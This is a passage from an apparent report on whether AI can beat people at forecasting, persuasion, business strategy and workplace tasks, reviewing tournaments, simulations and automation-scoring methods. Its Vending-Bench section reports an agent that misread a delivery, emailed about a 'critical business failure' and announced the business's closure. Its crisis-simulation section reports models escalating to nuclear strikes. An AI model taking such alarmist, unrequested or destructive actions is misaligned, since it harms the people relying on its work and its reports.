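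Back-tests are still useful to developers, who can run the same system on the same past questions with different instructions and see which version does best. People can't be retested this way because they remember what happened. But a developer who keeps the best of many versions will tend to overestimate how well that version will do on new questions, even if no answers leaked into the back-test.

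### Tournaments against professionals

Metaculus avoids both back-tests and old human baselines by having bots and people answer the same questions in the same season. It compares a team of ten Pros, forecasters it selects for their track records, with a team of the ten best bots. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

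*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the Pros for every season in which both competed. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
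| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons and did worst in the fourth. Someone who extrapolated from those results would not have predicted the jump in 2026. The 95% confidence interval for spring 2026 ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so the Pros may still have had a small advantage, but almost certainly not one as large as the year before. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the two teams were close overall because the bots tended to win by larger margins.

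These tournaments are the best available test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction because they involve a group of trained people and current AI systems, but they don't match it exactly. The questions cover company results, sport and science as well as geopolitics, and all resolve within months. A median of ten forecasts may also be less accurate than the forecast of a team that has discussed the question.

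Individual Pros still have an advantage over individual bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring. Adding weaker bots to the team doesn't help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in summer, far worse than the top ten bots.

In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would surpass its community of forecasters by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. The results so far roughly fit the mid-2027 date, but the change from spring to summer was too small to distinguish from chance.

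### The Metaculus Cup and trading profits

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included whether any US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and what Brent crude oil would cost, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot alone, in less than 150 hours and for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

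The result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than the matches against the Pros. The Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and they were competing for a share of only $5,000. The scoring also rewards being close to the right answer for a long time. A bot can check the news on every question every day, which few people will do for that prize, so much of its advantage may come from checking more often. That would still be valuable to a customer, although Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that people could be just as accurate if they were paid to spend the time.

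Some AI forecasters have also made money. FutureSearch's system had increased a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi by 6% since June, and a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Profits are harder to explain by copying market prices, because a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to trade. But losing traders rarely publicise their results, and someone who repeatedly stakes most of his money can get rich through luck. Preseen did not reach the top five in the Cup.

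### Whether AI will pull ahead

Parity between AI and human forecasters is consistent with two expectations. If people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI should level off at about the human level or slightly above it. If not, AI should keep improving well past that level. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* gives the second outcome about a 70% chance.

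The best evidence that forecasts of world events are close to the limit of their accuracy is a 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves, which compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets reduced the typical error by only 3% for sports results and 6% for films' box office takings. If thousands of people with money at stake can hardly improve on a simple formula, most of the remaining error may be due to chance.

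Astral Codex Ten replies that small percentages can represent a lot of skill. For sports, a model that used the teams' records did 0.8 percentage points better than one that used only which team was playing at home. The market did another 0.4 points better, which is half the gain from knowing how good the teams were. Sports leagues also try to keep matches unpredictable, for instance by limiting what rich clubs can spend on players, so sport is a poor guide to politics.

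People differ in skill at forecasting world events. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore far from the best accuracy possible. Superforecasters might have been too, but the study can't show this because it only compared them with other people.

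AI systems also make mistakes that look avoidable. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that they can't open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply probability, and are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. Fixing these problems should improve their forecasts. It's unclear whether the improvement would be large enough to count as "meaningful", because a ten-point error worsens the Brier score only slightly.

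There is still little evidence on the prediction's main subject. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts of political events by experts and Metaculus users with those of three AI systems. This is close to the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but expert forecasts are available for only six events.

### Longer-term and conditional questions

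Governments often need forecasts for years ahead, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to be tested on such long-term questions. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic believes people still have an advantage on them. Developers can learn less from long-term questions because each answer takes years to arrive.

AI also has trouble with conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones, such as whether the Democrats will win. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that the institute's experts expect gradual improvement but think AI is still worse than top superforecasters.

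Even a good conditional forecast doesn't show what effect a choice would have. For example, if rising unemployment made both a Democratic victory and a stock market crash more likely, crashes would be more common after Democratic victories even if the party's policies had no effect on the market.

### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion covers only attempts to get people to act against their self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor think many experiments don't meet this condition. One example they give is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of its tests, people said whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI system, which required no sacrifice. In others, they could give a £20 bonus to charity. People often donate to charity voluntarily, so persuading them to do so is very different from persuading them to do something dangerous.

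By this standard, even an experiment in which AI raised far more money for charity than professional fundraisers would not refute the prediction, because donors may be glad to have given the money. It would show that AI was better at an important kind of persuasion, and it would count against a broader claim that people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be.

A closer test would have AI systems and trained people try to persuade participants to make a choice that lowered their own payment and helped nobody they cared about. Researchers could ethically run this test with small sums but not with someone's savings or safety, so the most worrying version of the prediction is the hardest to test.

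The argument from irreducible error is also weaker for persuasion. In forecasting, the unknown future limits everyone's accuracy, and the formula for the Brier score shows how. No similar formula gives a maximum for the share of people a persuader can convince. If the best human persuader convinced 10% of her listeners, some of the other 90% might have been unpersuadable, but others might have been convinced by a better argument or a more patient speaker. Narayanan and Kapoor mention limited patience as a minor human weakness and admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for it.

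The number of people an AI can talk to may matter more than how persuasive it is. A fraudster can hold only a few conversations at a time, while a program can hold thousands. A program that convinced 1% of a million people would do far more harm than a person who convinced 10% of a thousand, even though the prediction that AI won't be more persuasive than trained humans would still be correct.

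## Strategic decisions in business, policy and war

People with a good forecast still have to decide what to do. A government that puts the chance of an invasion at 30%, for example, must choose between arming, negotiating and waiting, and its choice may change that chance. Management researchers call such choices strategic when they commit resources and shape results for years. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) give five reasons these choices are unusually hard: their parts depend on each other, the stakes are high, the commitments are partly irreversible, feedback is late and noisy, and there are no clear precedents or rules.

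### Entering a market

Suppose a Danish maker of electric bicycles is deciding whether to sell in Canada. Almost every property that made Go tractable is missing.

| Property | Go | Entering the Canadian market |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Win the game | Directors may weigh profit, growth and risk differently |
| Options | The rules determine every legal move | Someone has to think of them, such as opening shops, buying a local firm or leasing bicycles to couriers |
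| Simulator | Exact and fast | None that shows how customers and rivals would respond |
| Opponents | One, bound by the same rules | Several, who may cut prices, sue or lobby for a tariff |
| Feedback | A clear result at the end of each game | Years of sales figures, mixed with the effects of weather, exchange rates and luck |
| Repetition | Millions of games | Perhaps once |

Suppose entry would earn €10 million if the main Canadian rival keeps its prices and lose €6 million if the rival cuts them. Entry is then profitable on average if the chance of a price cut is below 62.5%. No archive records how often this rival has cut prices in response to Danish bicycle makers. The chance also depends on how the firm enters, since a trial in one city might not provoke a response. And if the firm enters and loses €6 million, the directors still won't know whether they chose badly, because entry was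 a good bet if the chance of a price cut was 40%.

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, an essay that introduces a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, sorts strategic questions into four levels by the causal reasoning they require:

1. **Predicting a trend**, such as how many electric bicycles Canadians will buy.
2. **Estimating the effect of a familiar action.** The delivery company DoorDash might notice that customers with coupons buy more, for example, but many of them would have bought anyway.
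3. **Carrying an action into an unfamiliar setting**, such as a market with different laws and institutions.
4. **Inventing a new model of how to succeed**, such as a product or a kind of business that nobody has tried.

Relevant data get scarcer at each level. Whether to enter Canada is mostly a third-level question, but the directors would also need first- and second-level questions answered.

### The case against AI strategists

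The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* illustrates it with Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu infections from internet searches. The program had learned that infections are high in winter and low in summer, so it missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which began in March and peaked in October. Google's engineers then tried to improve the algorithm. An alternative is a very simple rule, such as predicting that next week's figure will match the latest one, which adapts within a week when conditions change.

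Gigerenzer is not opposed to algorithms as such, and he designs some himself from the simple rules that people use. One is a short decision tree for identifying volatile banks (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Director Emeritus Gerd Gigerenzer*).

His principle is a good warning against fitting a model with hundreds of variables to thirty past market entries. How it applies to language models is less clear, since they don't need to be trained on market entries and could use a simple rule themselves. Show notes from El Podcast list chess and translation as areas where, by this principle, AI works. But translation is much less well defined than chess, since a sentence has many acceptable translations. AI also now roughly matches professional forecasters on short-term questions about world events, which are far from stable. The principle can guide forecasts only if people agree on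 which tasks are stable before seeing whether AI can solve them.

*Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) applies more directly to language models, contrasting AI's predictions from data with human reasoning from theories about causes. Its main example is heavier-than-air flight. Around 1900, the record of failed attempts suggested that people would not fly soon, and a model trained on everything written by then would probably have predicted the same. The Wright brothers had a theory of what a flying machine needed, and they built gliders and a wind tunnel to test it. Felin and Holweg use the term "data–belief asymmetry" for this gap between what the data support and what someone believes. The gap matters because a belief can lead people to run experiments that produce new data.

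The bicycle maker might similarly believe that Canadians would ride through the winter if someone sold them the right tyres, although past sales suggest otherwise. The firm could test this by selling the tyres in one city. However, most people who believe something against the evidence are wrong, and the Wrights are famous because they were an exception. The argument explains how a strategist can be right when the data point the other way, but it doesn't show that people can tell in advance which unlikely beliefs to back. It also doesn't rule out that an AI system could propose a theory and design the experiment to test it.

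McBride argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026) that language models excel at strategic tasks to the extent that these depend on well-established, widely available knowledge. This limits them more in strategy than in medicine, because a correct diagnosis is useful even if every other doctor would have made it, while a plan gives nobody an advantage if every rival gets the same one from the same model.

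Some AI developers also see limits. In February 2026 Hassabis said that current systems are not good at true creativity, continued learning or long-term planning, according to the Indian Institute of Science's transcript, *Fireside Chat* (2026). He added that taste, which in science includes asking the right question, is probably the hardest thing for machines to imitate. A good strategist needs to plan far ahead and decide which questions to ask, so these limits would matter in strategy too, though Hassabis was talking about general intelligence and science rather than business and did not claim that the limits were permanent.

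### The case for AI strategists

In 1943 Alan Turing told Claude Shannon that he wasn't interested in building a powerful brain, only a "mediocre" one like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) retells the story to argue that an AI strategist only has to beat executives, who may be a weak baseline. People can attend to only a few factors at once, are often too confident in simple explanations, and give different answers to the same question on different days. Office politics can also filter the information that reaches the person who decides.

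Much of an executive's strategic work also consists of thinking up options and rating them, which a language model can do in writing. A general model can attempt this without a simulator of the Canadian bicycle market because it has learned from descriptions of many firms. It can also compare hundreds of options without getting tired.

The shortage of data affects people too, since the Danish directors have never entered Canada either. So neither side's argument settles whether AI or an executive would choose better. Experiments can help if they measure the quality of the decisions and not just whether human judges like them.

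### Writing and rating business plans

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), by Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, tested language models on material from a start-up competition and an accelerator, a programme that helps new companies get started. Allen and McDonald's summary reports that evaluators preferred business plans edited by GPT-3.5 to the human versions by 0.14 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the edited plan would get the higher rating about 54% of the time. The summary also reports that GPT-3.5's own ratings of start-ups correlated at 0.52 with those of expert judges.

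Both results measure agreement with human judges, not whether the preferred plans made more money. A model could agree with the judges because it makes the same mistakes they do.

An experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group shows that such ratings can mislead. On one business case that required interpreting noisy information about a particular firm, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation than those who worked without it, yet their write-ups received higher marks for quality. Newer models might solve that case, but this would not make persuasive writing a better measure of good advice.

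More thorough analysis does not guarantee better predictions either. The Academy of Management's Technology and Innovation Management division summarises an experiment by Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim in which managers evaluated strategic options under time pressure. Managers with AI help considered more factors and felt more overloaded, but their foresight was no better than that of managers without it.

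### Picking start-ups

Csaszar and colleagues compared models' and people's predictions about 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. All the projects had launched after the models' training ended. GPT-5 wrote an anonymous summary of about 500 words for each project, leaving out how much it had raised so far. The forecasters made their predictions within 72 hours, and the researchers deposited them in an online archive before the results came in.

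Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons in all, and had to say which project would raise more. A project's number of wins determined its rank. The same 870 comparisons were split among 346 managers, about three each. Three current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without electronic help.

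| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |

The last column shows the total raised by a forecaster's five favourites as a percentage of the total raised by the five most successful projects. Picking at random would give 19% on average.

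These results are promising for AI, but the lead over skilled people is less certain than the paper suggests. The difference in correlation between Gemini and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Gemini was also picked as the best of about 20 models after the results were known, while the investors had only three chances at a good score. The best person ordered roughly 60% of pairs correctly according to the paper's introduction, but 67% according to its detailed results, which makes the gap 12 points instead of 19.

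The managers' results depended heavily on the measure. They were barely better than chance at ordering pairs of projects but did as well as many leading models at finding the big successes. One project raised $481,926, about 41% of the top five's total, so anyone who left it out of their five favourites could not score above 59%. A venture capitalist might care more about finding that one project than about ordering the other 29.

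Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. The models' results were broadly similar on a second sample of 26 projects, but no people took part in that test.

Unlike the studies of business plans, this experiment measured accuracy against real outcomes. But it tested only one part of strategy, since the forecasters did not have to invent an option, commit their own money or respond to a rival. A project that raises a lot on Kickstarter may also still fail as a business. Most of what the experiment tested is first-level prediction in the four-level scheme.

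### Managing a simulated company

A business simulation can test a series of connected decisions. Allen and McDonald chose one that business schools have long used for teaching. The player runs a fictional battery maker for up to eight years. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget between an established battery, which initially brings in 80% of revenue, and a new technology. Around the fourth year, foreign competition hurts sales of the established battery. The new technology needs several years of research before it pays off, but its sales can then grow very fast. A player who invests too much in it too early may lose so much money that the company fires them.

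The researchers tested 34 models and compared the main commercial ones with 249 MBA students attempting the simulation for the first time. Because guides to the simulation are available online, they changed the names of the company, products and customers. Four of six models could explain how to win when asked about the simulation under its real name, but none could when asked under the new name.

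The overall score averages total profit, total revenue, and revenue from the new technology in the final year, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, scored highest, and several similar models also beat the students' average. Later models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average. GPT-5 made high profits but tended to stop research on the new technology.

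Whether that was a bad strategy depends on the objective, which neither the students nor the models were told. Suppose one player scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology, while another scores 0.6 for all three. With equal weights, the second player wins by 0.60 to 0.43. If profit counts for 70% and the other two for 15% each, the first wins by 0.69 to 0.60.

Misunderstanding the goal does not explain the whole gap. When the researchers told GPT-5 to focus on the new technology, it improved slightly but still did worse than the best models had done without that instruction. The students, however, had an advantage, because their course covered how new technologies displace old ones, which is the lesson the simulation was designed to teach. The simulation also measures the quality of decisions only in a world where investing patiently in the new technology pays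 off. GPT-5's caution might look wise in an industry where most new technologies fail.

### Running a shop

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, tests AI agents on small business decisions whose consequences last for months. An agent manages a simulated vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices, and its score is the combined value of its money and stock at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with an average of about $2,200, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844.

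Some runs failed badly, which the average does not show. In its shortest run, Claude thought that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and so could not stock the machine. A shopkeeper would probably have waited a day for the delivery, but Claude looked for a support team that did not exist, sent an email about an imminent "critical business failure" and announced that the business was closing. When the simulation kept charging its daily fee, Claude sent an emergency email about unauthorised charges.

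*AutoVend* (2026) makes the job harder by giving the agent a network of machines, a shared warehouse and a charge for every restocking visit. Of the five language-model agents tested in October 2026, four did worse than a program that restocked by fixed rules. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or on the skill of human players. It also shows that an AI system can beat an inexperienced person and still be a worse choice than a simple program.

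In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind *Vending-Bench*, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop rarely had a losing week.

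Project Vend measured real profits, but from only one shop run by an AI agent, with no human shopkeeper for comparison. Most of the customers worked at an AI company, and many enjoyed trying to trick the agent. The project is therefore better evidence of how such agents fail than of how they compare with people.

### International crises

Crisis simulations are even harder to score than the game Diplomacy, which at least has a winner, because researchers can't observe what would have happened in a real crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulations of eight fictional countries, with the same model controlling every country in a given simulation. On each turn, a country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike, and a separate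 language model described the consequences.

All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the simulation began without a conflict. A few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The study measured how often the models escalated, which doesn't establish how good their decisions were. Escalation can be a mistake, but a country that never threatens to respond may invite an attack. The study also had no human players, so it can't show whether officials would have acted similarly or with more restraint.

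In a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models. The two groups broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The study measured agreement with experts, who may themselves be wrong about how to handle such a crisis.

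In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on 21 simulated nuclear crises played by the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. This is a good reason to keep such models away from real weapons, but it is weak evidence about their strategic skill, because the models had information that no real people would die and the game's designers decided what a nuclear strike would achieve.

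### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would need many comparable decisions, observable outcomes, and a control group of people who face the same choices. It would also need random assignment, so that the AI system doesn't get the easier cases.

A retail chain could run a randomized trial when it chooses sites for new shops. For each town on its list, it would randomly assign either its managers or an AI system to pick the site. The directors would set the objective in advance, such as profit after three years. The chain could also use a simple rule to choose some of the sites, as a third method to compare.

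The test would need a large number of decisions. Suppose managers choose a profitable site 60% of the time and AI does so 70% of the time. The expected gap would reach two standard errors with about 180 sites in each group, and even then the test would miss the difference about half the time. A big chain might open those 360 shops in a few years, but the Danish bicycle maker, entering one new country a year, would need 360 years.

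Governments could run similar tests on decisions that hundreds of towns make separately, such as how to spend a road safety budget. No such test is possible for a decision to go to war, so forecasters will have to judge AI's ability there from simulations and its record on smaller choices. *Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that AI will enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. If so, the first convincing results will come from choices like where to open a shop, and they may be weak evidence of how well AI can decide whether a company should enter the Canadian market.

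## Scoring jobs and tasks by their features

A retail chain can test AI on choosing its shop sites, but economists studying AI's effect on the whole labour market can't test it on each of thousands of tasks, so they score tasks by their features. The oldest of these methods still in common use scores tasks only by whether they are routine.

### Routine and non-routine work

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Programmers have to spell out every step of an ordinary program, so they can't automate a task if nobody can state its steps. The economists also separated mental from manual tasks, which gives four groups.

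| | Mainly mental | Mainly manual |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | Record-keeping and calculation, where computers replace people | Sorting and repetitive assembly, where machines replace people |
| **Non-routine** | Medical diagnosis and legal writing, where computers make people more productive | Cleaning and truck driving, where computers make little difference |

A task is "routine" here if someone could write down the rules for doing it, however often it is done. Working out an unusual company's tax bill is routine, even though it may happen only once, because an accountant could write down every rule. People recognise their friends' faces every day, but that task isn't routine because nobody can list the steps.

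This distinction worked well for the computers of its time. Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated that it could explain about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers in the United States between 1970 and 1998. Machine learning makes the distinction less useful, because developers can supply examples instead of steps, as they did with X-rays.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed the difference to evolution, which has refined senses and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Seeing takes a lot of computation, but people find it easy because so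 much of the brain does it for them.

Forecasters often turn the paradox into a rule that AI will master the oldest human skills last. The rule fits some cases, since a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and household robots are still far less capable than people. But by the mid-2010s networks could recognise everyday objects in photographs about as well as people, while in 2021 the best system still failed nearly all the competition problems in the MATH dataset. Vision is a much older skill than mathematics, so the rule gives the wrong order here. The abundance of labelled photographs probably mattered more than how long ago animals evolved eyes.

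Memorable examples also make the paradox look more reliable than it is. Chess and folding laundry fit it well, but a fair test would need a list of tasks chosen without knowing how machines did on them.

### Driving

Both rules imply that driving is hard to automate, because it is non-routine and depends on perception and movement. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Levy and Murnane used the example of turning left across oncoming traffic. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules a driver follows, because the driver has to take in so much at once. In March 2004, the US military's research agency held a desert race for driverless cars, and the best vehicle covered less than 8 miles of a course of about 140. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year.

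Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. The Chinese company Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars have about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over the same distance. Remote staff can advise the cars in confusing situations, and the cars drive only in areas Waymo has prepared for, so a forecast that AI would "drive anywhere a person can" would still be wrong.

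Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down all the rules of a left turn. Developers instead trained networks on recordings of real traffic and had them practise in simulators. Like the Go programmers of the 1990s, the two economists correctly judged the method they knew but did not foresee the one that worked. Anyone who took their pessimism to mean "not in the next fifteen years" would still have been right. But a forecaster in 2004 could not have used the routine-work rule or Moravec's paradox to tell whether automating driving would take 16 years or 60.

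### The 47% estimate

By 2013 Google was already testing driverless cars on public roads, and Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University concluded that the routine-work rule was out of date. In *The Future of Employment* they asked what still held machines back. They named three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They then estimated each occupation's risk in four steps:

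1. **Labelling.** With a group of machine learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations they felt confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.
2. **Features.** They described each occupation with nine ratings from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. Finger dexterity, for example, belongs to the first bottleneck, originality to the second and negotiation to the third.
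3. **Classification.** They trained a program to predict the labels from the nine ratings, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
4. **Adding up.** They counted an occupation as high-risk if its probability was above 70%. These occupations employed 47% of US workers.

Frey and Osborne reported that the program reproduced their labels well, with an AUC of about 0.89. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. But this AUC shows only that the nine ratings can be used to reproduce the researchers' opinions about jobs, and the program would have learned any mistakes in those opinions. It also gave fashion models a 98% probability of automation, presumably because the nine ratings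 don't capture what fashion models are hired to do.

Frey and Osborne's 47% is an estimate of what would become technically possible to automate, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They left out wages, regulation and the speed of adoption, so it is not a forecast of job losses, though it is often mistaken for one. Nobody can give the estimate a Brier score, because it has no firm date and no test of what counts as automatable.

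Later researchers got much lower figures by looking at individual workers. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of what people did at work and found that 9% of US jobs were at high risk. People with the same job title often do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability, but only about a quarter of the clerks in the survey worked with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. This variation is a good objection to scoring whole occupations, but it doesn't establish that 9% is right, because Arntz and her colleagues built their estimate on Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

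Employment figures are a more independent check. A 2021 study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found that, across 21 countries, employment grew between 2012 and 2019 by about 6% in the occupations at highest risk of automation and 18% in those at lowest risk. The ranking therefore seems to contain some information, though trade and changing tastes also affect employment. Because employment grew even in the highest-risk occupations, a "high risk" rating is not good evidence that an occupation is about to disappear.

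### Suitability for machine learning

Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock scored tasks instead of occupations. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had proposed that machine learning suits a task with clear inputs and outputs, large digital datasets and clear feedback. The task should not need long chains of reasoning that draw on common sense, a detailed explanation of the answer, or physical dexterity. It should also tolerate some errors, and the right answers should not change quickly.

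In 2018 the three researchers turned these ideas into 23 statements. They paid online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with each statement for 2,069 work activities in O*NET. They averaged the ratings to score each activity, then averaged the activity scores to score each occupation. Massage therapists had the lowest score, 2.78, and concierges the highest, 3.90.

The range is narrow for a scale from 1 to 5 because nearly every job mixes suitable and unsuitable activities. The researchers concluded that firms would have to reorganise jobs to benefit from machine learning, and that machines could fully take over few occupations, if any. That conclusion has held up well for radiologists.

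Averaging can hide a single low score that matters more than the rest, though. A task that scores 5 on seven criteria and 1 on the eighth still averages 4.5. If the task is controlling a nuclear reactor and the eighth criterion is tolerance for errors, that average is useless. Frey and Osborne's idea of a bottleneck works better here, because one missing ability can be enough to keep a person in the job.

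### Exposure to language models

*GPTs are GPTs*, published in 2023 by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, has a simpler test. A task is "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for it, with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 sorted O*NET's tasks into those a model could speed up this much by itself, those for which it would also need extra software, and those it couldn't speed up this much either way. The main measure is the share of an occupation's tasks that are exposed, with those that need extra software counted as half. If an occupation has 20 tasks, and a model could speed up four by itself and another eight with extra software, the occupation scores (4 + 0.5 × 8) / 20, or 40%.

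Eloundou and her colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by AI, and about 19% could have at least half affected. Their measure of exposure does not distinguish between helping a worker and replacing her, and the raters had to imagine software that did not yet exist. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that judgements about whether AI can do a task depend on the systems raters know, so they go out of date with each new generation of models.

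Records of what people use AI for avoid some of this guesswork. Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, used data on four million Claude conversations that Anthropic had matched to O*NET tasks. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each task from 1 to 10 on 35 criteria, which they grouped into seven characteristics, such as creativity and routine. People used Claude most for non-routine tasks that required creativity, complex work and a lot of thought. 5% of the tasks accounted for 59% of the conversations.

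This is nearly the reverse of the routine-work rule, but it doesn't show that language models are worse at routine tasks. Companies had already automated many of these tasks, such as payroll, with ordinary software, so people don't need a chatbot for them. The data also measure how often people ask Claude for help, not how often the help is good. And one of the five ratings in Agarwal and colleagues' score for routine is "susceptibility to automation", so the feature meant to explain AI use already includes Gemini's estimate of what AI can do.

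### Driving a passenger across a city

The four methods produce very different results for a taxi driver's work. The suitability and exposure results below come from applying the published criteria to driving alone, while Frey and Osborne's figure covers the whole occupation.

| Method | Main reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work (2003) | Nobody can write down rules for every traffic situation | Little scope for computers |
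| Frey and Osborne (2013) | Taxi drivers need little originality or negotiation | 89% probability of being automatable |
| Suitability for machine learning (2018) | Plenty of data and clear feedback, but errors are dangerous and rare situations call for common sense | Mixed |
| Exposure (2023) | A language model can't halve the time a journey takes | Not exposed |

Frey and Osborne did best here, but Eloundou and her colleagues did better on writing. Frey and Osborne gave writers and authors about a 4% probability of automation, because writing scores high on originality. Eloundou and her colleagues rated the same kind of work as highly exposed to language models, which now produce a great deal of usable prose.

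The scores disagree partly because they cover different technologies. A taxi driver's job can correctly get a low score for exposure to language models and still be lost to a driverless car, so forecasters who quote a score should say which technology it covers. The rest of the disagreement comes from what people knew when they made the rubrics. In 2013, driverless cars were in the news and fluent chatbots did not exist. Each method did best on the technology its designers had just seen.

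### Matching demands to abilities

Rating tasks and AI systems separately is one way to keep scores from going out of date. A task's demands change slowly, so when a new model comes out, only that model needs to be rated. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built such a system, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

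ADeLe has 18 scales for rating a task's demands. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge such as natural science. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. In a classic psychological test, for example, a child has to work out that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. This task may need level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

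Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, following written instructions. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the ratings five people had settled on together, with an average correlation of 0.86.

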